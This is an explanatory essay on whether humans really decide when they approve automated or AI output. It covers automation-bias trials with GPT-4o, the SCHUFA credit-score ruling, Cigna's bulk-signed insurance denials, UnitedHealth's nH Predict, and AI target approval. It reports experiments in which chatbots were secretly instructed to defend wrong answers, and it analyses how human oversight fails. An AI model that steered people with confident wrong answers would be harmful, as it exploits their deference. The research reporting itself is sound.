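A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 repeated the basic idea with language models. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half got the chatbot's ordinary recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

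Doctors with the ordinary recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the chatbot.

The averages cover all six cases, including three where the advice was sound. If the doctors given flawed advice did as well as the others on those three, their first choice was right in roughly 62% of the cases with planted errors. So the errors lowered their accuracy substantially, but they still got most of those cases right. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. The advice was also wrong in half the cases, which is much worse than a hospital would knowingly accept.

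### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included participants who worked without AI. They use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where someone deliberately hands over one part of a problem, as with a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest.

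Their three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could ask the chatbot GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and confidently defend the tempting wrong one on others.

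In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. The people with the chatbot asked it about a little over half the puzzles.

| | Worked alone | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Took the chatbot's answer, if they asked it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

People who consulted the chatbot took its wrong answer 80% of the time, but this figure exaggerates how often the chatbot changed the result, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves. Out of 100 people working alone, about 54 got a puzzle wrong. If those who asked the chatbot were equally able, then out of every 100 who asked, about 54 of the 80 who followed it would have been wrong anyway, and the other 26 would have been right without it. This estimate fits the overall results. People asked on 53% of puzzles, and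 losing 26 points on those would lower overall accuracy by about 14 points, which is how far it fell.

Out of a hundred people, about 46 would have been right alone, but no more than 20 were right after asking the chatbot, so asking led more than half of those who would have been right to a wrong answer. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers grew.

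Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Their participants had no reason to suspect sabotage, and most had probably used chatbots that got such questions right. The experiment shows that people don't check enough to notice when a normally good tool has become a bad one. In the Aghion–Tirole model, this corresponds to a boss who keeps approving her adviser's proposals after the adviser's interests have changed.

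### What makes people check

Money and feedback helped people reject a chatbot's wrong answers in the third of Shaw and Nave's experiments. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers, and they solved 63.3% of the puzzles with the chatbot, compared with 64.2% when they had to work without it.

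Because the payment and the feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Conditions were also unusually good for checking. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so checking was often useful. Feedback arrived within seconds, whereas the office manager might learn about an error in her tax return two years later.

In another of the experiments, a 30-second limit cut the accuracy of people working alone from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it did not reliably change how often people followed wrong advice (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). Across the three experiments, people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer usually replaced it with another wrong one. They corrected only 6% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% overall. An approver may sense an error but not have time to correct it, and an override rate would still count the rejection as a success.

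Accountability is hard to create. In simulator research with professional pilots, performance did not change significantly when experimenters demanded accountability. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but that comparison was made after the fact, so it may only show that conscientious people check more. Requiring a signature on a form is more like the experimenters' demand than the pilots' own sense of duty.

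Raees and Papangelis describe people relying less blindly on AI when the harm from a mistake clearly outweighs the effort of avoiding it, as with an email to their boss, than when they are classifying the mood of a tweet. People who lack expertise in a task rely on AI more, especially as the task gets harder, so people check least where they would find it hardest to notice an error.

Many designers hope that a tool which explains its reasoning will help. The evidence so far is discouraging:

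- In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised people's relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case. They also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. People moved towards the tool whether it was right or wrong.
- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. All of this came from following good advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.
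- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, and people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may simply go to the evidence first.

One would expect these results if a tool's explanations are soft information in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Raees and Papangelis list few measures that help, and one of them is making people think before they see the answer.

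Most of this research involves people with no expertise in the task. Of the 22 experiments in the Raees and Papangelis review, 20 used novices, often crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. Studies of pilots and doctors suggest that experts also follow bad advice, but these studies are too few and too different from one another to show how much less often experts do so than novices.

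### People who ignore good advice

Experts can also rely too little on machine advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose cases using conventional resources, either with or without a language model. The model did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

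The doctors who had the model therefore lost most of its advantage. Some may have distrusted its answers. Others may have asked it narrow questions and never seen the diagnosis it would have given for the whole case. In both cases the doctors were the effective decision-makers, and their patients would have done better if the model had decided. A hospital that measures only accuracy would conclude from such a result that it should remove the doctor from the decision, which matters to anyone who wants to keep people in charge.

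Other research supports this result. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics describes a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. The article also reports that about three quarters of studies on algorithm aversion find that people tend to reject algorithmic advice even when they know it is more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. One person can easily show both algorithm aversion and automation bias, although the experiments on them seem to contradict each other, as the pharmacist did by overturning ten good doses and passing 43 bad ones.

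Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object that such measures often miss when AI is useful to clinicians. A doctor might ignore a tool's diagnosis and still benefit from a test it suggested. This is a fair criticism of acceptance rates, but it has less force against a trial that had graders score the doctors' whole reasoning and found no significant gain.

A person and a tool together can outperform each of them alone only if the person can recognise the tool's errors. Schemmer and colleagues point out that this depends on the kind of error. Nobody can pick out random errors, so the best policy in that case is to follow whichever of the two is right more often. If the errors are systematic, someone who learns the pattern can follow the tool in general and overrule it where it fails. The office manager's van is an example, because she knows about next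 year's contracts and the tool never has that information.

In some of these experiments, people using the tool did slightly better than either people or the tool alone. Skitka's students with the aid beat both the aid and the students without it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, against 46% for people alone and about 50% for the chatbot. But these gains come from tasks that participants could do themselves. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far better. As the tool improves, its remaining errors will tend to be ones that people find difficult too, and *d* will fall along with *q*.

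### Losing the skill to check

The detection rate can also fall because the person loses skill. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators, and there is now some direct evidence from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopy. In procedures performed without the AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from about 28% in the three months before the system was introduced to about 22% in the three months after.

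One would expect this pattern if doctors who get used to a system that highlights growths search less actively themselves. But the study was observational, and the mix of patients, the workload or something else may have changed between the two periods. It also measured only what doctors found without the tool. A hospital where the AI is always on might accept the loss, but it would matter if the system failed or missed a kind of growth that the doctors would once have noticed.

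The doctors in Poland, like Bainbridge's first generation of monitors, already had a skill they could lose. There is little research on people who learn a task with AI from the start. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that few researchers have studied automation bias at that stage of training. An experiment with planted errors can measure how many a student catches today, but researchers would have to follow students for years to find out how many they would have caught if they had learned without the tool.

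## The European court ruling on credit scores

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that a company producing credit scores can be making decisions about borrowers, even though it never grants or refuses a loan. The court based this on evidence of what an organisation normally does. Courts usually have to rely on such evidence, whereas experimenters can plant errors to find out whether an approver decides anything.

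### A refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that collects data on consumers, estimates how likely each is to repay a debt, and supplies the estimates to lenders. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman identified in court papers as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which data it had used or how much each item counted. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

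OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The resulting judgment, *OQ v. Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called the SCHUFA case.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

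According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, a bank employee made the final decision to refuse OQ's loan. Companies had generally understood that having a person at the last step kept the whole process outside Article 22. The court's reasoning doesn't mention the employee.

### Where the court found the decision

The court applied three conditions, all of which must hold.

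- There must be a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring was automated, and nobody disputed this.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

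The court concluded that producing a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It therefore did not have to ask whether the bank's employee had thought about the application, because on its reasoning the decision had already been made when the score arrived.

The court also argued that any other reading would leave people unprotected. Someone subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no such explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how the score is calculated. A bank employee who doesn't know this lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

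In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority, but the court asked who had real authority. Its test is how far the outcome depends on the score, regardless of who signs, so the same reasoning could apply to an insurer whose doctors sign off a program's denials in bulk. The test protects only the person the decision is about, so the office manager couldn't use it to complain about her tax tool. It is also unclear how far the test applies to a bank that calculates its own scores, because the court stressed that three parties were involved and that, without its ruling, the applicant could get an explanation from neither the bank nor the scoring company.

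### How strong is "strongly"?

The court did not quantify "draws strongly", but it also wrote that the score plays "a determining role". According to the law firm Härting, the Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had written of companies relying "decisively" on the score "according to established practice". MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* interprets the judgment as covering scores that play a determining role even when they are not the only factor.

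There was little evidence that the lender in OQ's case depended on the score. In this type of proceeding, the Court of Justice interprets the law and takes the facts from the national court, whose question assumed that the lender drew strongly on the score. Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, call this assumption questionable in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. In their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider other factors too.

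Such a clause is weak evidence of what lenders do, because a lender can honour it and still let a low score decide the outcome. Suppose a bank refuses everyone below a threshold, then weighs income, savings and collateral for everyone above it. The bank considers several factors overall, but it rejects applicants below the threshold on their score alone. Nathan Genicot says in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that many lenders work this way.

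A more serious weakness is that "in almost all cases" is an acceptance rate, which doesn't show whether lenders followed the recommendation or would have made the same decision without it. Two banks could each refuse 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If their loan officers had read the same files without the scores, the first bank might have refused 60 and the second 95. The score would then have changed the outcome for at least 37 applicants at the first bank and perhaps only two at the second.

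A bank that wanted to show that it didn't draw strongly on the score could therefore have officers decide a sample of cases before they see the score, or give them test files with altered scores and count how many decisions change. The judgment doesn't require such a trial, and a bank with a lower refusal rate might not bother. An applicant can't run one herself, because she sees only her own refusal.

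Genicot points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and not when another does. This creates a different problem for credit agencies, which have to tell people about automated decisions before processing their data, when they can't know how every bank, landlord or employer will use the score. He suggests treating all credit agency scores as decisions, and notes that US law already requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used. His rule would be easier to apply, but it would no longer depend on who makes the decision.

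### Relying on a good score

A lender may follow a score closely because the score is accurate. In the Aghion–Tirole example, the boss with the better adviser accepted far more of the adviser's proposals and was better off as a result. Accuracy is not part of the SCHUFA test, so a more accurate score is more likely to count as a decision, because lenders have more reason to follow it.

If one of the exceptions applies, the agency has a set of duties. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a German law on credit scoring could provide an exception, and it doubted that this law was compatible with the GDPR. A national law that authorises the scoring must require sound statistical methods and the correction of inaccurate data, and must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. These duties make sense even when the scoring is very accurate, because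 a method that is right on average can still be wrong about OQ if her file contains errors, and the agency is the company that knows how the score works.

The court said more about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the procedure had used her data to reach its result, and that a formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the claim against the customer's right to an explanation.

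So the rule makes relying on an accurate score more burdensome without forbidding it. It could also have a perverse effect. A bank that approved 30 of every 100 low-scoring applicants by lottery would no longer refuse them "in almost all cases", even though its officers would have exercised no judgment and it would probably make more bad loans. The trial with altered scores would reveal this, because the bank's decisions would still depend on nothing about the applicant except the score.

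### Rules that examine the reviewer

Other rules concern the person in the process. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which four drivers challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. The company had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome. Uber had to prove both, and they are close to two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set, epistemic access and causal power.

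The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a similar idea to the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations on what qualifies. It also relaxed the restriction on solely automated decisions, most of which are now lawful with safeguards. An employee who studies each file carefully but almost always follows the score might count as meaningfully involved under the UK wording, while the score could still count as the decision under the SCHUFA test.

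Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, when a company designs the system. Providers of high-risk AI, which includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness does not ensure that they can resist it. Skitka's students knew that their monitoring aid could fail, and they still followed most of its wrong recommendations.

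Article 14 doesn't set a detection rate or make compliance depend on whether the overseers ever change anything. It also doesn't yet apply to these systems, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the amendment. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

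### Proposed changes to Article 22

In the SCHUFA case, the court called Article 22 "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article to state instead when solely automated decisions are allowed. The EU's data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026).

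The more important change is to the exception for contracts. At present, a company that claims automation is necessary may have to explain why a human couldn't do the job equally well. Under the proposal, the claim would not fail merely because a human could do the job. Turki reports that researchers at the European Trade Union Institute think this would have strengthened Uber's position, because Uber could have argued that it needed automated fraud detection to perform its contracts with drivers.

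The first draft from the member states' governments appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, a move the campaign group EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In May 2026 the Council of the EU (2026), where those governments negotiate, circulated a draft that restored the "right not to be subject" wording but would also let companies automate a decision that a human could take. The governments agreed their position in October, but the old Article 22 still applies because the European Parliament has not settled its own. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do so in February.

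None of these texts redefines a decision, so the SCHUFA test would probably still apply, but more companies that fail it could rely on the contract exception. Proving dependence might also become harder. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse personal data requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Uber drivers used such requests to find out how the company's systems affected their work. The Council's May draft would limit refusals to cases where the company can show abusive intent.

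### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe it. They typically restrict fully automated decisions, require that officials keep their discretion, or require that human involvement be meaningful. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. People often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and they override it in the wrong cases. By offering false reassurance, the policies also make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools, and when a tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person supervising it.

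He would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

Green's argument is strongest against rules that a company can satisfy by having a person present. It has less force against the SCHUFA ruling, which does not let the bank or the agency take the score outside Article 22 by having an employee sign the decision, and against the Dutch judgment, which Uber lost even though it had human reviewers.

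But the safeguards that follow from Article 22 include a right to human intervention, and Green's doubts apply there as well. A reviewer with the same data and the same formula will tend to confirm the score. He is more useful when the applicant can tell him something the score doesn't reflect, such as that a debt on her file belongs to somebody else. Most of the evidence that people are bad at correcting algorithms comes from people who had no such extra information, so it doesn't rule out that these hearings could be useful. However, they only help people who ask for one, and an applicant who never learns that she was refused a loan because of a wrong entry has no reason to ask.

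## Insurance denials signed in bulk

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Patients there don't have to ask for human intervention, as refused borrowers in Europe do. How much the doctor really decides depends on how the insurer organises the work.

### Cigna's list

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain that wouldn't go away. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna, the insurer that managed his plan, refused to pay for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, one of the doctors the company employs to review claims, signed the denial letter.

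In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna produced such letters. Its system, PXDX (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), uses a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which Cigna accepts each one. When a claim arrives, software checks whether the diagnosis is on the list for that procedure. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for denial, and a medical director signs a batch of denials electronically. Former employees said that the doctors never opened the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty denials took ten seconds.

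According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. Nobody has published how many claims doctors pulled out of a batch, but at 1.2 seconds a claim they can't have based their decisions on patients' records.

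### Why the doctors didn't look

PXDX is a lookup table. Anyone at Cigna could have read the list, and a reviewing doctor who opened van Terheyden's file could have seen within minutes why his own doctor wanted the test. The volume of claims and the cost of reviewing them were enough to make doctors approve the tool's denials, even though the tool was easy to understand.

Former executives said that denying a claim the ordinary way, with a nurse screening it and a medical director reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars. For cheap tests, Cigna had found it less expensive to pay the claim. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to its bulk-denial list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without review. Officials estimated that the change would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Even at $200 each, ordinary reviews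 of those claims would have cost about $3.6 million. Cigna added the test, and on these figures the change saved money only if doctors denied the claims without an ordinary review.

In the Aghion–Tirole example, the boss stops checking because her adviser is usually right. Cigna had a reason not to check even if the list was often wrong, because patients paid the bills Cigna wrongly denied. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of nearly 80 doctors working full time for two months.

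The effective decision-makers were therefore the people who wrote the list. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created it, says it identified unneeded or even harmful care that Cigna had a right not to cover, and that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle". Insurers can use a list to apply a sensible policy consistently, and it may be right about most claims. But it can't account for why a particular patient needed a test, and the doctor's signature implies to the patient that somebody considered this.

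A doctor who opens the patient's file can still make a bad decision. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the blood test, and Cigna paid.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It called the allegation that its doctors could reject claims without examining them "incorrect", but repeatedly declined to explain further. It also said the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment.

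After publication, Cigna raised four specific objections, which ProPublica reported along with its own answers.

| Cigna's objection | ProPublica's answer |
|---|---|
| The article described refusals to pay as denials of care | The article didn't say this, and it quoted Cigna making the distinction |
| It reported that doctors had incentives to deny care | It didn't say this |
| It gave the impression that Cigna used billions in savings to raise its profits, when clients received the savings | The figure came from an expert who developed PXDX, and Cigna gave no evidence of how much it passed on |
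| It implied that every claim goes through PXDX | It stated that not all claims do |

None of the four objections contradicts the 1.2-second figure or the signing in batches. Cigna's account of faster payments may be true for claims that match the list, but it doesn't explain why doctors signed the others without reading them.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse the company of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PXDX is an "algorithm" and that Cigna's decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits. Whether PXDX is an algorithm matters little for the question of who decides, since a printed list could have had the same effect.

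In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. According to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), he dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for the denied benefits but let them amend their complaint. Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, by Cigna's account, PXDX had never processed their bills. In August 2026 the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), with questioning of Cigna's representatives still to come. The court has not yet ruled on whether signing a batch counts as reviewing the claims in it.

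### UnitedHealth's prediction

The tool in the other case, nH Predict, is used for a harder judgement. It compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that manages care for people leaving hospital, including members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide federal Medicare benefits.

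Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage.

The most serious allegations concern the staff. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, credits the target to the news site STAT. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*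 (2025) describes the complaint's allegation that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the model. That allegation also cites STAT, so the two are not independent evidence.

One per cent of a 20-day stay is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement. If it applied to an average, an employee could keep one patient longer only by discharging others early.

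UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. It describes nH Predict as a support tool that helps patients, families and staff plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care in time. During a stay, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, periodically reviews whether the patient still needs the facility. Coordinators can approve more coverage but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that the stay is still necessary, a medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's records without relying on nH Predict.

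If this is accurate, a doctor judges every denial on its merits. The prediction could still affect who gets denied, because the coordinator uses it to help set review dates and chooses which patients to refer. Suppose a coordinator refers ten of 100 patients, and the doctors deny five. Under pressure to shorten stays, she refers 20 more. Even if the doctors deny only a third of the extra cases, denials more than double, although no doctor has seen a prediction or decided carelessly.

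The filing also includes a sworn statement from a naviHealth vice president, who said that from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for approval before a patient entered a facility to a medical director. UnitedHealth maintains that the doctors never relied on the reports to deny care. That is hard to establish from the doctors' recollections, given how poorly pilots in simulators remembered what they had checked.

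### What the court has asked for

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law overrides most of the patients' claims. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on something close to the difference between formal and real authority, although a court could still decide that the contract requires only a physician's formal decision.

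UnitedHealth resisted handing over much of the evidence. On 9 March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered it to produce:

- its policies for assessing claims for nursing facility care since January 2017, more than two years before it began using nH Predict
- documents about nH Predict's design and purpose, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
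- records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors
- documents from the company's internal AI review board
- the names of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

She refused the patients' request for the source code, data and medical guidelines behind the tool. The refusal probably matters little, because those materials would help show whether the predictions were good, while the personnel records could show whether anyone was free to disagree with them. UnitedHealth had argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny coverage, but the measures matter if coordinators control which cases the doctors see.

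The older documents would allow a comparison of decisions before and after the tool arrived. Elkins cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But UnitedHealth began using both in July 2019, so the increase could be due to the software, the new contractor's staff or its policies.

Elkins left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions for later in the case. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, she later gave the company an extra month because of the volume of records. In September she let UnitedHealth add a defence about damages, over the patients' objection that it was too late, and moved the deadline for their expert evidence to 14 October. Almost three years after the suit began, the court had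 still not considered who made the decisions.

### How many denials were wrong

The often-quoted 90% error rate for nH Predict comes from the complaint. Potter explains that it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those numbers alone are compatible with almost any overall error rate, because nobody has re-examined the other 99,800 denials, and patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

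Such a low appeal rate also means wrong denials cost the insurer little. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who wasn't involved in developing PXDX, described the reasoning to ProPublica as "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

### No time to judge, or a penalty for judging

Cigna's doctors had no time to judge the claims they signed, so they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. UnitedHealth's coordinators allegedly had the time but were penalised for using their judgement, which gave them a reason not to act on what they knew. A minimum review time would help Cigna's patients, but it would not stop coordinators from being penalised for keeping someone in a facility too long.

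The alleged penalty would also be harder to detect than Cigna's fast reviews, which the company's own spreadsheets exposed. A coordinator's records could show regular assessments and long conversations with families. Her decisions would match the predictions closely, but they would also match if the predictions were excellent. A target of this kind even makes the tool look accurate, because staff have to discharge patients on the predicted day. An auditor could get around this by giving coordinators altered predictions, much as a bank could test its loan officers with altered scores, as long as the coordinators faced no consequences for disagreeing.

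### What state laws count as a decision

When ProPublica reported on PXDX, regulators said they expected medical directors to examine patient records and use their expertise, but the rules ProPublica described were vague. California required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Maryland required doctors reviewing claims under employers' group plans to be objective and flexible. Maryland's regulator thought a doctor who was truly rubber-stamping the software's output would have difficulty complying. Some Cigna executives had worried about a "legal gray zone", but a former official said the company's lawyers approved the idea.

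Newer laws are more specific. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to decide that care isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires the insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

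A doctor who signs fifty unopened claims in ten seconds would break both laws. But neither law sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to report how often their doctors disagree with the software, so a regulator would need internal records like Cigna's spreadsheets to prove a violation. The laws also focus on the person who issues the denial, so a medical director could comply by carefully reading every file she receives, even if a target had determined which files reached her.

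Neither law covers everyone. The US Department of Labor regulates plans in which employers pay directly for their workers' care. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so a patient in Lokken's position probably couldn't rely on either law.

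## Military target approval

Armed forces that use AI to choose targets generally say that a person approves every strike. That person's formal position is much like a Cigna medical director's when signing a denial, although a patient can appeal a denial and nobody can undo a strike. The two cases with the most public evidence are Israel's war in Gaza and the US-Israeli war on Iran, and much of that evidence comes from anonymous officers and officials.

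### From data to strike

Militaries call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain. The US military runs much of its chain through the Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describe the division of work roughly as follows.

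| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture | Interpret images and maintain the target database |
| Listing | Suggests possible targets and sorts them by type, such as radar station or missile battery | Compile lists, some of them years ahead, which military lawyers examine |
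| Ranking | Orders targets by strategic importance | Set the criteria |
| Planning | Finds the unit best placed to strike, and proposes weapons and lines of attack | Choose a plan by clicking on it |
| Approving | Displays the target and the plan | Approve or refuse |
| Assessing | Reads damage reports and produces a new list of targets | Judge what the strike hit |

Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this. Albergotti reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes.

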